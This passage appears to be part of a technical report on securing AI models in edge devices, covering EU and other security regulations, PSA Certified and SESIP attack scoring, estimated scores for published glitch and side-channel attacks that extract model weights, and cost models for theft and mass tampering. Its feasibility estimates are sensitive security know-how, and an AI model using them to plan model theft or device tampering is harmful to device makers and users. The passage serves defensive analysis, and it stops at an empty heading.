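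If the camera connects by Wi-Fi, the binding EU security rules for it currently come from the Radio Equipment Directive. Since 1 August 2025, the directive has required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. Equipment that handles money must also protect against fraud.

Makers usually show compliance by following EN 18031, a standard whose three parts correspond to these aims. It requires, among other things, access control, secure storage and updates that the device checks for authenticity. The Commission recognised the standard in January 2025 with some restrictions. For example, if users can choose to run the device without a password, the maker can't rely on the standard alone and needs an outside body to assess the device.

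EN 18031 sorts what needs protecting into security, network, privacy and financial assets. The key that verifies an update is a security asset, and the camera's footage of customers is a privacy asset. Model weights that are a trade secret have no category of their own. The maker therefore has to stop a stranger from installing a fake update, but it could leave the model file unencrypted and still meet the standard.

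EN 303 645, from the European standards body ETSI, is a voluntary baseline for consumer devices and has influenced rules in several countries. It bans universal default passwords and requires secure storage for keys and other sensitive security parameters. Some of its provisions are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow it, but others, including secure boot, are only recommended. A device can therefore meet the standard without checking its software at start-up.

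### The British and American schemes

The United Kingdom's product security regime, which has applied since 29 April 2024, is much narrower. Makers of consumer devices may not use easily guessed default passwords. They must publish a contact for reporting security problems and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't set the length of that period, and it doesn't require signed software or encrypted storage. It covers a camera sold to businesses only if the maker also sells the same product to consumers. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

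The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission created in March 2024 for wireless consumer products. The label would tell buyers that a device meets criteria based on work by the US standards agency NIST, and a code on it would link to details such as the support period. The commission opened an investigation into the programme's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, over its ties to China. UL withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the mark. Under an executive order from June 2025, federal agencies should require the label on consumer devices they buy from 4 January 2027.

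Since 2020, California has gone further than the federal scheme by requiring connected devices to have reasonable security features suited to their function and to the information they hold. This general duty is broadly similar to the first requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The AI Act and ETSI's baseline for AI

Unlike these rules, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is specifically about machine learning, but it applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks".

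A camera that recognises only goods is probably not high-risk. One that compared customers' faces with a list of people banned from the shop would be a remote biometric identification system, which the law lists as high-risk wherever it allows such systems.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as biometrics, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Both sets of security requirements would then start to apply to the face-recognition camera within nine days of each other.

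A high-risk product that fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that article requires. The maker's risk assessment must cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The European Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle further questions about how the two laws fit together, which later guidance may address.

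ETSI has published a baseline for securing AI systems, EN 304 223, which grew out of a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025. It covers AI systems from design to disposal. Developers have to analyse threats, including data poisoning and attempts to recover training data. They also have to publish cryptographic hashes of model components they supply to others, so that recipients can detect a swapped file. If they offer a model over a network interface, they have to guard against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries.

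This is the only document here that consistently treats the model itself as something to protect. It is voluntary, though, and limiting network queries does little to stop a thief who has the camera.

### Attacks that a compliant camera may not stop

If the maker sold the goods-recognition camera in 2028 and did only what the Cyber Resilience Act clearly requires, it would sign its updates and the model, encrypt stored data, close the debug port and fix flaws promptly. The table shows how the attacks described so far would probably fare against that camera.

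| Attack | Requirement that bears on it | Could it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model file | Integrity | Unlikely |
| Reinstalling an old signed model | Integrity and updates | Yes, if the maker sets no minimum version |
| Flipping a bit in the loaded weights | Integrity | Yes, if the camera checks the model only at start-up |
| Glitching the chip on a workbench | Security appropriate to the risk | Yes, on an ordinary processor |
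| Copying decrypted weights from memory | Confidentiality | Yes, for someone who gains control of the processor |
| Reading weights from emissions | Confidentiality | Yes, given enough time |
| Training an imitation on the camera's answers | None | Yes |

The Act requires makers to keep each security update available for at least ten years so that people can still repair older devices. This also helps attackers, who can download a genuine release with a known flaw for an old-version attack. The Act doesn't mention minimum version numbers, though a careful risk assessment should lead makers to set them.

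The integrity requirement covers data that the product is processing, including model weights in working memory, but how much protection they need depends on the risk. This camera runs only its maker's software, so the maker could reasonably rate the risk of bit flips from Rowhammer as low and check the model only when it loads. That decision would be much harder to defend if shops could install other companies' apps on the camera.

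Most of the attacks in the lower half of the table require physical possession of the device and let the attacker steal the model. A compliant camera is fairly well protected against strangers on the network, but rather poorly protected against an owner who is willing to spend time attacking it.

### Whose secrets the law protects

This pattern fits the view that these laws protect users and networks and leave makers to protect their own trade secrets. The Act's recitals support that view by naming two problems: widespread vulnerabilities with too few security updates, and users who know too little to choose secure products. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act*, a 2025 law article, describes the Act's aims the same way.

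The wording of the requirements also supports this reading. Integrity means freedom from changes that the user hasn't authorised, so a shopkeeper who alters their own camera is not the kind of attacker the Act is meant to address. Authorities can act against a product that complies with the Act if it still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers health, safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest, but a maker's lost sales are not on that list. The Act explicitly protects trade secrets in one provision, which binds the officials and testers who see a maker's documents.

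The contrary reading starts from the duty to match security to risk. The confidentiality requirement covers all data, the risk assessment must consider "the assets to be protected", and the definition of risk doesn't specify who suffers the loss. An expensive model is an asset, and a thief has more reason to attack it than a cheap one. On this reading, a maker that ships a valuable model in a plain file has broken the law, even if only its own business suffers.

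For tampering, the opposing reading is convincing. If an altered output could injure someone, the loss is greater and the Act already requires stronger protection, whatever the product's class. A pressure alarm in a chemical plant needs stronger protection than the shop camera, and its maker can't justify weak protection by pointing to the price.

Reading the Act as requiring makers to protect every model against theft goes too far. An authority would be fining a company for failing to guard its own property, which does nothing about either of the problems the Act was written to solve. But a stolen model can also hurt other people, for example if a thief uses the copy to find packaging that every shop's camera misreads. The model's secrecy then protects users, so the maker should include it in the risk assessment. How much secrecy the Act requires in such cases depends on the harm a copy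 could do to others, and the cost of training the model hardly matters.

A maker that wants to protect its investment in a model may be able to use the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. The directive lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain or use their secrets, but only if the companies took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A company that left its weights in an unprotected file would have trouble proving that it did. The directive also allows people to take apart and study a product they lawfully possess, unless a contract or other valid legal duty forbids it. A competitor who buys a camera and extracts the model may therefore have a defence against a trade secret claim, though copyright or contract law might still help the maker.

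## Certification levels and how an attack is scored: PSA Certified and SESIP

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to match a product's security to its risks but gives them no scale for measuring security. Chip certification schemes provide one. A laboratory attacks the chip, scores each attack by its difficulty, and checks that the chip resists every attack up to a set score. The maker of the shop camera can then choose a chip based on its test result instead of relying on the chip company's claims.

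Arm and several partners launched PSA Certified, a security certification scheme, in 2019. PSA stands for Platform Security Architecture, an Arm specification. More than 250 chips, software products and devices had certificates by September 2025, according to GlobalPlatform (2025). Level 1 is open to chips, software and devices, while the higher levels are for chips (GlobalPlatform, *About PSA Certified*).

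### From a questionnaire to laboratory attacks

At Level 1, the maker answers written questions and a laboratory reviews the answers. The questionnaire from PSA Certified (2024) includes questions on code integrity, passwords and privacy, and has sections on the Cyber Resilience Act and the British rules. Nobody tries to break into the product, but a chip without secure boot or with an unprotected debug port should still fail.

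From Level 2 upwards, a laboratory attacks the chip's root of trust.

| Level | Laboratory's work | Attacks it considers | Highest score the chip must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the maker's answers | None | None |
| 2 | 25 working days | Attacks that someone can repeat on other devices remotely | 15 |
| 3 | 35 working days | Also attacks that need physical access to each device | 20 |
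| 4 | No standard number of days | Also harder physical attacks, such as lasers and multiple glitches | 24 |

PSA Certified includes planning and report writing in the 35 days, which leaves less time for the attacks. The testers can see the chip's internal design, which partly makes up for the shorter time. Level 3 is meant for products that a thief can get hold of and has reason to attack, such as a smart door lock.

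PSA Certified (2024) announced Level 4 in April 2024 and named AI models among the assets the level could protect. Level 4 covers only secure enclaves and secure elements. A secure enclave is a small security processor inside a larger chip, and a secure element is a separate chip. Both store keys and encrypt data.

A chip company can build a Level 4 enclave into a chip whose root of trust otherwise meets Level 3. PSA Certified calls the combination Level 3+SE. Level 2+SE, which has existed since late 2022, similarly puts a Level 3 enclave in a Level 2 chip. Combining levels lets a company spend most on protecting the keys and less on the software around them.

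Infineon was the first company to submit a chip for Level 4, but Silicon Labs received the first certificate. The certificate covers Secure Vault, the security subsystem of the company's SiXG301 wireless chip, as Cooley (2025) announced in *Pioneering the Future of IoT Security*. The evaluation included fault injection and side-channel tests, according to Keysight's *PSA Certified Security Assessment*, an account of the laboratory's own work.

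### SESIP and the move to GlobalPlatform

The higher levels use SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, which is also the European standard EN 17927. Coombs describes it in *PSA Certified now available with GlobalPlatform’s SESIP evaluation methodology* as a method for other schemes to adopt. A scheme writes a SESIP profile, which specifies the security functions that a type of product must have and how thoroughly the laboratory must check them. Laboratories can reuse the results for one component when they evaluate a product that contains it.

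SESIP's numbered levels don't match those of PSA Certified. For example, the Level 4 profile from PSA Certified (2024) is based on SESIP level 3, with a stricter requirement for resisting attacks. A buyer comparing two chips therefore has to check which scheme each level belongs to.

GlobalPlatform, the standards organisation that maintains SESIP, took over PSA Certified in September 2025. It said the levels and the evaluation method would stay the same. Arm still has a large role, because one of its directors, Rob Coombs, chairs the working group that develops the scheme. GlobalPlatform published its *SESIP Profile for PSA Certified Level 2* (2025) in November and its scoring rules in December.

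### How the points add up

Under GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), the laboratory gives every attack a score called its attack potential. It scores the attack in two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification covers all the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds on a first unit. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another unit, using what the first attacker learned.

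| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to an hour 0, a day 1, a week 2, a month 3, longer 5 | Up to an hour 0, a day 3, a week 4, a month 6, longer 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5 | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6 | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 3, critical 5 |
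| Samples needed | Fewer than 10: 0, fewer than 30: 1, fewer than 100: 2, more: 3 | Fewer than 10: 0, fewer than 30: 2, fewer than 100: 4, more: 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke items 7 | None 0, standard 2, specialised 4, bespoke 6, several bespoke items 8 |

Standard equipment is anything an attacker can easily buy, such as a computer or an ordinary oscilloscope. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke equipment has to be specially made or has restricted distribution. Restricted knowledge is available under a contract, while sensitive knowledge might come from leaked design documents or exhaustive reverse engineering. If an attack depends on luck, its time is how long the attacker needs for a 50 percent chance of success.

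The laboratory adds the points from both phases. If there are several ways to carry out an attack, the one with the lowest score counts. A chip fails if a single attack within the level's range succeeds, even if the chip resists harder ones. The maker can dispute the score before a separate certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

An attack that combines two techniques is scored as a single attack, not by adding the techniques' scores. If each technique takes two days, the combined attack takes four, which is still less than a week and earns the same points for time as either one alone. An expert who can do both also counts only once.

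### One glitch, repeated glitches and two glitches

In GlobalPlatform's glitch examples, the total score depends heavily on what the first successful attack reveals. In one, an expert using specialised equipment, public information and only a few samples spends up to a month finding a glitch that makes the chip accept unsigned software. Identification scores 11 points, with 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment.

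Suppose the glitch exposes a class secret, such as a shared key that authorises new software on every unit. With it, the expert can prepare a malicious update that a layman can install on another device in under an hour with standard equipment. Exploitation adds 2 points, for a total of 13. A Level 2 chip has to resist this attack even though the first break is physical, because the attacker doesn't have to glitch the other devices.

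If there is no class secret, the attacker must glitch every target. This takes up to a day (3 points), proficient expertise (2) and specialised equipment (4). Adding the same 11 points for identification gives a total of 20, the highest that Level 3 covers.

GlobalPlatform made a mistake in scoring its example with two glitches. It gave 6 points for needing up to a week to repeat the attack, but the value in the table is 4, so the total should be 21 instead of the printed 23. A separate example, in which a glitch makes the chip accept old firmware, has identical ratings and a total of 21. Both totals are above Level 3 and within Level 4, so the mistake doesn't change which level covers the attack.

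But if two glitches are so unreliable that repeating them takes more than a month, exploitation time scores 8 and the total rises to 25, beyond Level 4.

### A thief needs only one copy

The points come from a table for smart cards. Adding the two phases makes sense for bank cards because each card normally has its own keys, so a thief has to repeat the attack to rob another customer. If repeating the attack is slow, fewer people lose money.

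Because every unit holds the same weights, a thief who breaks one has the whole model and may never need to break another. In that case, the points for exploitation overstate how difficult the theft is. This is an inference from the scoring rules, not an argument GlobalPlatform makes, and its glitch examples concern keys and firmware.

The glitches that score 13, 20 and 21 each include 11 points for identification. They may be about equally difficult for a thief who wants one copy of a model, although the first is within the range of Level 2, the second within Level 3 and the third only within Level 4.

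Even an attack beyond Level 4 may have a fairly low score for the first break. GlobalPlatform describes a side-channel attack on a well-protected encryption circuit that scores 25 points, with 13 for identification, the first break, and 12 for repeating the measurements on another device. A first break that takes more than a month gets 5 points for time, whether it takes six weeks or three years.

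GlobalPlatform set the thresholds for the sum of both phases, so 11 or 13 should not be compared with them directly. A better comparison is to treat the model itself as a class secret. Copying the stolen file to another computer would then add about 2 points, as in the shared-key example, and the 20-point and 21-point glitches would both score 13.

At Level 2, a physical attack counts only if the secret it exposes allows an easy attack on other devices. A stolen model can help someone fool those devices, but it doesn't let anyone install software on them, so a laboratory might not count the attack. A chip could therefore pass Level 2 even if a glitch attack on one unit exposes the maker's model.

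The inference also has limits:

- A thief may develop the attack on blank chips, which contain no model. The thief then has to repeat it once on a finished product, so some or all of the exploitation points count.
- If researchers have already published the attack, the thief can skip most of the identification work. The exploitation points are then the better guide.
- A higher level usually means more protection against the first break too. Voltage monitors, for example, make it harder to find a working glitch in the first place.

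The full score is much more appropriate for tampering with other people's devices. An attacker who wants to alter a hundred cameras has to repeat a physical attack on each one, unless the first attack exposes a key that works on all of them.

### Scoring the Tesla glitch and the Edge TPU attack

The same table can give scores for the voltage glitch on Tesla's Autopilot computer and for TPUXtract, which infers a network's architecture from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU. These scores are rough estimates from the published accounts, not laboratory ratings.

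| Factor | Tesla: first break | Tesla: repetition | Edge TPU: first break | Edge TPU: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months: 5 | Up to a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Three and a half days: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
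| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **22** | | **23** |

#### Tesla

The months in the Tesla score are the time the Berlin team spent tuning the glitch on Hardware 3. The tuned glitch takes only seconds, but another attacker would still have to open the computer, remove components and perhaps adjust the settings, so the estimate allows up to a day to repeat the attack. It also assumes that the team used fewer than ten boards.

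Changing the assumptions moves the total a long way:

- The tools cost 600 euros. If a laboratory counted them as standard equipment, the total would drop from 22 to 18. GlobalPlatform usually treats glitching equipment as specialised, although it says a good home workshop might have it.
- Keysight thought that any professional hardware laboratory could carry out the attack. If one did so within a month, the total would be 20, or 16 with standard equipment.
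- Tesla doesn't publish the chip's design. If the laboratory counted the team's reverse engineering as sensitive knowledge, identification would gain 4 points and the original total would rise to 26.

The attack would most likely score between 16 and 22, in or near the Level 3 range, because the laboratory has to use the easiest route it knows. Laboratories must also test attacks that score just above a threshold, so a Level 3 evaluation would probably have included this glitch. Level 2 would not have required resistance to repeated glitching of individual cars.

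A thief who works on a board taken from a car needs only the first break to steal the weights. That break scores 13, or 9 with the quicker development time and standard equipment. If copying the stolen weights adds 2 points, the totals are 15 and 11. Both are within the numerical range of Level 2, though that level's rule about class secrets might still exclude the attack.

The scale also does not reflect some useful improvements. A second check during start-up could raise the average time for a successful Tesla glitch from six seconds to about 21 minutes. Both are under an hour, so the longer wait alone would add no points. The second check would add points only if it made the attack harder to develop or moved the total attack time into a longer category.

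#### The Edge TPU

The Edge TPU estimate assumes that TPUXtract took more than a month to develop, which seems likely for a new attack on an undocumented chip. It counts the probe, motorised table and oscilloscope as specialised equipment. A proficient person then spends three and a half days repeating the attack on MobileNet V1, which has 28 layers.

If developing the attack took less than a month, the total would fall to 21. If the laboratory counted the attackers' own analysis software as bespoke equipment, identification would gain 2 points and the total would be 25. A larger network would also raise the score. Exploitation takes about a month for the 242-layer network, which scores 6 or 8 points for time and brings the total to 25 or 27. Running the larger model would then leave the same chip open to an attack that Level 4 doesn't cover.

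The estimate also assumes the attacker can run test networks on the chip or on a second, open board. GlobalPlatform lets a maker argue for extra points if it sells its chips only in a locked state.

Leaving out exploitation would make less sense for this attack than for the Tesla glitch, because a development board used for practice holds no secret model and the theft happens when the attacker records the target's network. The points measure how difficult an attack is rather than what the attacker gains, so the Tesla glitch scores slightly lower even though it reveals the complete weights and this attack reveals only the architecture.

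### Scores for other attacks

The next table adds other attacks for comparison. Copying an app's model file is scored on the assumption that a proficient person finds the file within an hour using an ordinary computer, and that a layman can then do the same. For BarraCUDA, the attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards, the score covers only the first two layers on the older board. We assume that the first break takes an expert more than a month of development with specialised equipment, and that a proficient person then needs more than a month to repeat the attack with one computer doing the calculations.

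| Attack | First break | Repetition | Total | Lowest level whose range includes it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an unprotected model file from an app | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Estimate |
| Glitch that exposes a class secret | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2 | GlobalPlatform |
| Rowhammer, used to obtain a key | 9 | 8 | 17 | 3 | GlobalPlatform |
| Glitch repeated on each device | 11 | 9 | 20 | 3 | GlobalPlatform |
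| Probing external memory | 11 | 10 | 21 | 4 | GlobalPlatform |
| Two glitches on each device | 11 | 10 | 21 | 4 | GlobalPlatform, corrected |
| Tesla glitch | 13 | 9 | 22 | 4 | Estimate |
| Edge TPU, 28 layers | 13 | 10 | 23 | 4 | Estimate |
| BarraCUDA, first two layers | 13 | 14 | 27 | None | Estimate |
| Milling into a chip to probe its flash | 16 | 14 | 30 | None | GlobalPlatform |

The BarraCUDA score would fall to 25, still above Level 4, if several computers shared the calculations so that the attack could be repeated within a month. Extracting all the weights would take much more work, but the score could not rise much further because the attack already has the maximum points for time.

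Excluding the copied app file, the total scores range from 13 to 30, while the scores for the first break range only from 9 to 16. A buyer can't tell from the certificate's level alone how much of the difficulty comes from the first break.

TZ-LLM and similar systems protect a language model from the operating system but leave its decrypted weights in ordinary memory chips. In GlobalPlatform's example, reading keys or other secrets from such chips scores 21, one point more than Level 3 covers. Capturing gigabytes of weights might be harder than capturing one key, but the thief would need to do it only once.

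GlobalPlatform expects most laser attacks to score at least 21. The laser attack on a microcontroller's weights would therefore probably fall outside Level 3 as well. Rowhammer scores 17, so Level 2 doesn't require resistance to it, even though an attacker can carry it out entirely in software.

### What a chip certificate leaves out

An attack's score determines whether a laboratory has to test it, but only if the attack targets something within the certificate's scope. The scope covers the root of trust and any security subsystem it uses. The root of trust includes the start-up code, root keys, update checks and the mechanism that separates the secure processor mode from ordinary software.

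The Tesla glitch disrupts start-up code, so an evaluation of that chip's root of trust would cover it. The Edge TPU attack measures an accelerator's emissions while it runs a network. Unless the root of trust itself uses the accelerator, the laboratory does not have to test for this attack, whatever its score. Most attacks that use emissions to steal model weights are out of scope for the same reason.

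The ordinary operating system and apps are also out of scope. GlobalPlatform assumes that an attacker can find a flaw in this software and run malicious code there, and it adds no points to the attack's score for that effort. This is a sensible way to test the root of trust, which should withstand such an attacker. But if the maker keeps the decrypted model in ordinary memory, an attacker with the abilities the scheme assumes would have access to it.

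Certification is more useful for a model that runs in a trusted execution environment. A laboratory tests the barrier between that environment and the ordinary operating system, so a certificate is evidence that malicious apps can't simply read the model. However, the application that runs the model inside the environment isn't part of the root of trust and can still have flaws.

Level 4 has the narrowest scope because it covers only the enclave or secure element, not the rest of the chip. In its July 2024 beta profile, PSA Certified requires an enclave to provide secure start-up, secure updates, physical resistance and key storage. Attestation, secure debugging and encrypted storage for other data are optional, so a Level 4 certificate alone doesn't mean that a chip offers encrypted storage for a model.

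The profile requires the enclave to refuse older versions of its own software, but it doesn't require the device to refuse older versions of a model. The maker has to add that check, though a buyer could easily assume the certificate covers it.

A function that passes in a component doesn't automatically pass in the complete chip, because the result also depends on how the device maker connects and uses the parts. The profile requires the link between the enclave and the main processor to be protected from eavesdropping. GlobalPlatform cites a case where the security company Dolos Group obtained a disk encryption key by reading an unencrypted link from a security chip. The enclave may also offer software isolation features that the device maker never uses.

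The Level 4 profile assumes that whoever signs updates is trustworthy and that the maker protects its keys, so it doesn't cover a stolen signing key or an employee who plants a backdoor in a model before signing it. No certification level prevents someone who has the device from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

An attack's score can fall after the laboratory has finished its evaluation. GlobalPlatform expects bespoke equipment to become specialised over time, and specialised equipment to become standard. Its example of standard equipment is ChipWhisperer, an inexpensive open-source tool for measuring and glitching chips. A side-channel attack on an encryption key with this tool scores 17, partly because the first attacker has to be an expert. If better software let a proficient person make the first break, the score would be 14.

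### The makers' claims for the scheme

David Maidment of Arm said in PSA Certified's launch announcement that Level 4 would help keep devices and the models on them safe from tampering and theft, today and for the next ten years. The same announcement describes the protection more narrowly, as applying to models "during device boot and at rest".

A Level 4 enclave can protect the key to an encrypted model and help verify the model's signature before the device loads it. Someone who steals the storage chip would have to overcome well-tested hardware to read the model. Many apps ship their models unencrypted, so this would be a big improvement.

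But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and this usually happens outside the enclave. An attacker may be able to read them from memory or measure the accelerator's emissions. The promise for the next decade is also hard to support, because the attacks that people can afford in 2034 will probably differ from those the laboratory tried in 2024.

The scores don't support the claim by Cooley, Silicon Labs' chief technology officer, that Level 4 confronts "the most advanced, real-world adversaries". PSA Certified equates Level 4's limit of 24 points with "moderate" on the smart-card scale, although its announcement calls the protection "high". In GlobalPlatform's example, an attack that mills into a chip and probes its flash scores 30. Level 4 would cover that attack only if it exposed a class secret and so became easy to repeat.

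Cooley's claim that an independent laboratory tested the product against physical attacks is better supported. But the certificate applies to Secure Vault, not the whole SiXG301, and it doesn't show how well the chip would protect a model while running it.

Everyone making these claims has a commercial interest. Arm designs processors, Silicon Labs sells the certified chip, and Keysight offers the evaluations. PSA Certified explains that chip companies also choose their laboratory and get a quote from it. The certification body's review reduces the risk that a laboratory will be lenient with a customer, and the published scoring rules let outsiders check at least part of the reasoning.

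A certificate is still much better evidence than a maker's own assurance that its chip is secure. At Level 3, a laboratory has spent weeks trying to break the start-up checks and the barrier around the secure processor mode. A buyer who wants to protect a model also needs to know where the weights are decrypted and whether the laboratory examined that part of the chip. The security target, the document that defines what the laboratory evaluated, should show whether that part was included.

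## Choosing a level from the model's value and the harm of a false output

The device maker has to decide how hard a chip should be to break, a property that a laboratory can measure. No published scheme sets out how to choose this level for small devices that hold models, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no comprehensive framework even for comparing the defences. Three schemes made for other purposes match protection to the possible loss or harm, and a device maker can borrow from each.

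### Three published scales

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations to sort their edge AI systems into three tiers: safety-critical, business-critical and operational. A system's tier depends on what happens if it fails, whether it affects anything physical, and whether people could take over by hand.

Starting from the consequences works well for tampering. But the guidance doesn't give different protections for each tier, so an organisation that classes a device as safety-critical still has to work out what kind of attacker to prepare for. The tiers also reflect the interests of the device's user. A factory loses little if someone copies the model in its inspection camera, but the camera's maker may lose its main advantage over competitors.

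IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in refineries and power stations, grades protection by the strength of the attacker. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview, describes four levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attacks with the same means and knowledge, but with extended resources and high motivation.

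The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum because level 1 covers only coincidental or casual misuse. The institute runs a certification programme, so it has an interest in higher levels. Its argument is sound for protecting a device's integrity, but weaker for protecting the secrecy of a model that hardly anyone would bother to steal.

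The standards allow for that difference. IEC, one of the series' two publishers, explains that a level is a list of seven numbers, one for each kind of requirement. Part of a plant might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for data confidentiality. A maker can grade a model the same way.

One part of the series covers embedded devices, but the standards as a whole assume that the equipment's owner is defending it, for example by dividing the network into zones and controlling access. That assumption fails when someone buys a camera to steal its model, because the owner is then the attacker.

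The research organisation RAND designed its five levels for the weights of the most advanced AI models. RAND (2024) defined them in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups |
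| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's example measures for level 2 include keeping weights on servers rather than local devices, so a camera with a model inside would already fall short. Higher levels call for guarded data centres and limits on how fast data can leave them. Such a limit can greatly slow the copying of a file of several terabytes, but a 20-kilobyte model could be copied almost at once. RAND also left integrity out of its scope. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) contrasts data centres, which have several layers of security, with edge devices, where models are more exposed to theft and tampering.

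Later work has moved even further from small devices. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, and require the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connections. They also note that the threat models for commercial AI chips with protected memory exclude physical attacks. Those attacks are the main worry for a device sold to the public.

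*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing, which includes trusted execution environments, ranked fourth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. A module built for data centres might eventually lead to a cheaper version for devices, but device makers can't rely on that in their plans yet.

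*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on secret research methods, offers the most useful idea for a device maker. It specifies what it takes to stop a given attacker, but leaves each organisation to weigh a secret's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

### When theft pays and when tampering pays

Stealing a model is profitable when V > C, where V is what the copy is worth to the thief and C is the cost of one break.

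V may be much lower than the cost of training the model. A thief won't spend $100,000 on stealing a model if they can buy an equally good one, or train an imitation on the device's answers, for $20,000. V is therefore at most the cost of the cheapest alternative.

Tampering with many devices depends on four quantities. N is the number of devices, g is the attacker's gain from each, F is the cost of the first break, and r is the cost of repeating the attack on each device. The attack pays when:

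N × g > F + N × r

Suppose the first break costs $100,000, each altered device earns the attacker $5, and each repeat costs $1. The attacker makes $4 per device after the first break and needs more than 25,000 devices to profit. If each repeat costs $5 or more, the attacker loses money no matter how many devices there are.

The two conditions require different defences. Against theft, the maker has to make the first successful extraction harder or make a copy less valuable. Giving every device its own key doesn't help much, because the thief needs only one device.

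Making the first break harder has less effect against mass tampering because the attacker spreads its cost over all the devices. If the attacker can reach a million devices, adding $1 million to the cost of the first break adds only $1 per device. Unique keys are very useful here because, without a class secret, the attacker has to do some work on each device. Even a few dollars' worth of work per device may make the attack unprofitable.

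A thief compares the cost of extracting a model with the value of the copy, not with what extraction used to cost. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a chip with the weights built into its circuits. It estimates that this would raise the cost of extracting a model from about $1,000 to at least $50,000, and calls the increase a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. But if extraction costs $50,000, stealing a model that cost $500,000 to train pays when the copy is worth just over a tenth of that training cost. The paper also acknowledges that someone with physical access could recover the weights by measuring the chip's power use.

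Both conditions assume that attackers want money and don't fear punishment. A saboteur may accept a loss, and the risk of prison may deter a thief who would otherwise profit. RAND points out that states develop attacks once and use them many times, so a new target may cost them far less than the full price of a break. The conditions also leave out harm to victims. An attacker might gain $500 from an alteration that kills someone, so the maker has to consider that harm separately.

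### Assumed costs for the four levels

The next table gives an assumed cost of defeating a device protected at each of the four IEC 62443 levels. The standards do not include these costs.

| Level | Assumed cost of the first break | Assumed cost of each repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $1 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $20 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $5 million | $20,000 |

For comparison, the tools for the Tesla glitch cost 600 euros. If four people each spent four months on it at $5,000 a month, their time would have cost $80,000, which falls between the assumed first-break costs for levels 2 and 3.

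The method is to choose the lowest level at which the attack is no longer profitable, then check whether the possible harm justifies a higher one. The figures for the three devices are also assumptions.

| | Thermostat | Factory inspection camera | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a copy to a thief | $3,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Devices the attacker alters | 500,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Gain from each altered device | $3 | $4,000 | $500 |

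#### A thermostat with a cheap model

The thermostat's model predicts how long a house takes to warm up. The maker adapted it from a free public model in a few days, and a competitor could do the same for about $3,000. Breaking even level 1 protection costs $5,000, more than building a similar model, so level 1 is enough for secrecy and the maker can leave the weights unencrypted.

Tampering is more attractive because there are so many thermostats. An attacker who controlled half a million of them could threaten to switch off the heating in winter and demand a ransom of $3 per thermostat, or $1.5 million in total. At level 1 the attack costs $505,000, so it is profitable. At level 2 repeating the attack on each additional thermostat costs $20, far more than the $3 ransom, so the thermostat needs level 2 for integrity. The maker should use signed updates, close the debug port and avoid any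 shared secret that would let an attacker install software remotely. A simple mechanical switch that turns on the heating near freezing point would limit the damage if these protections failed.

#### A factory camera with an expensive model

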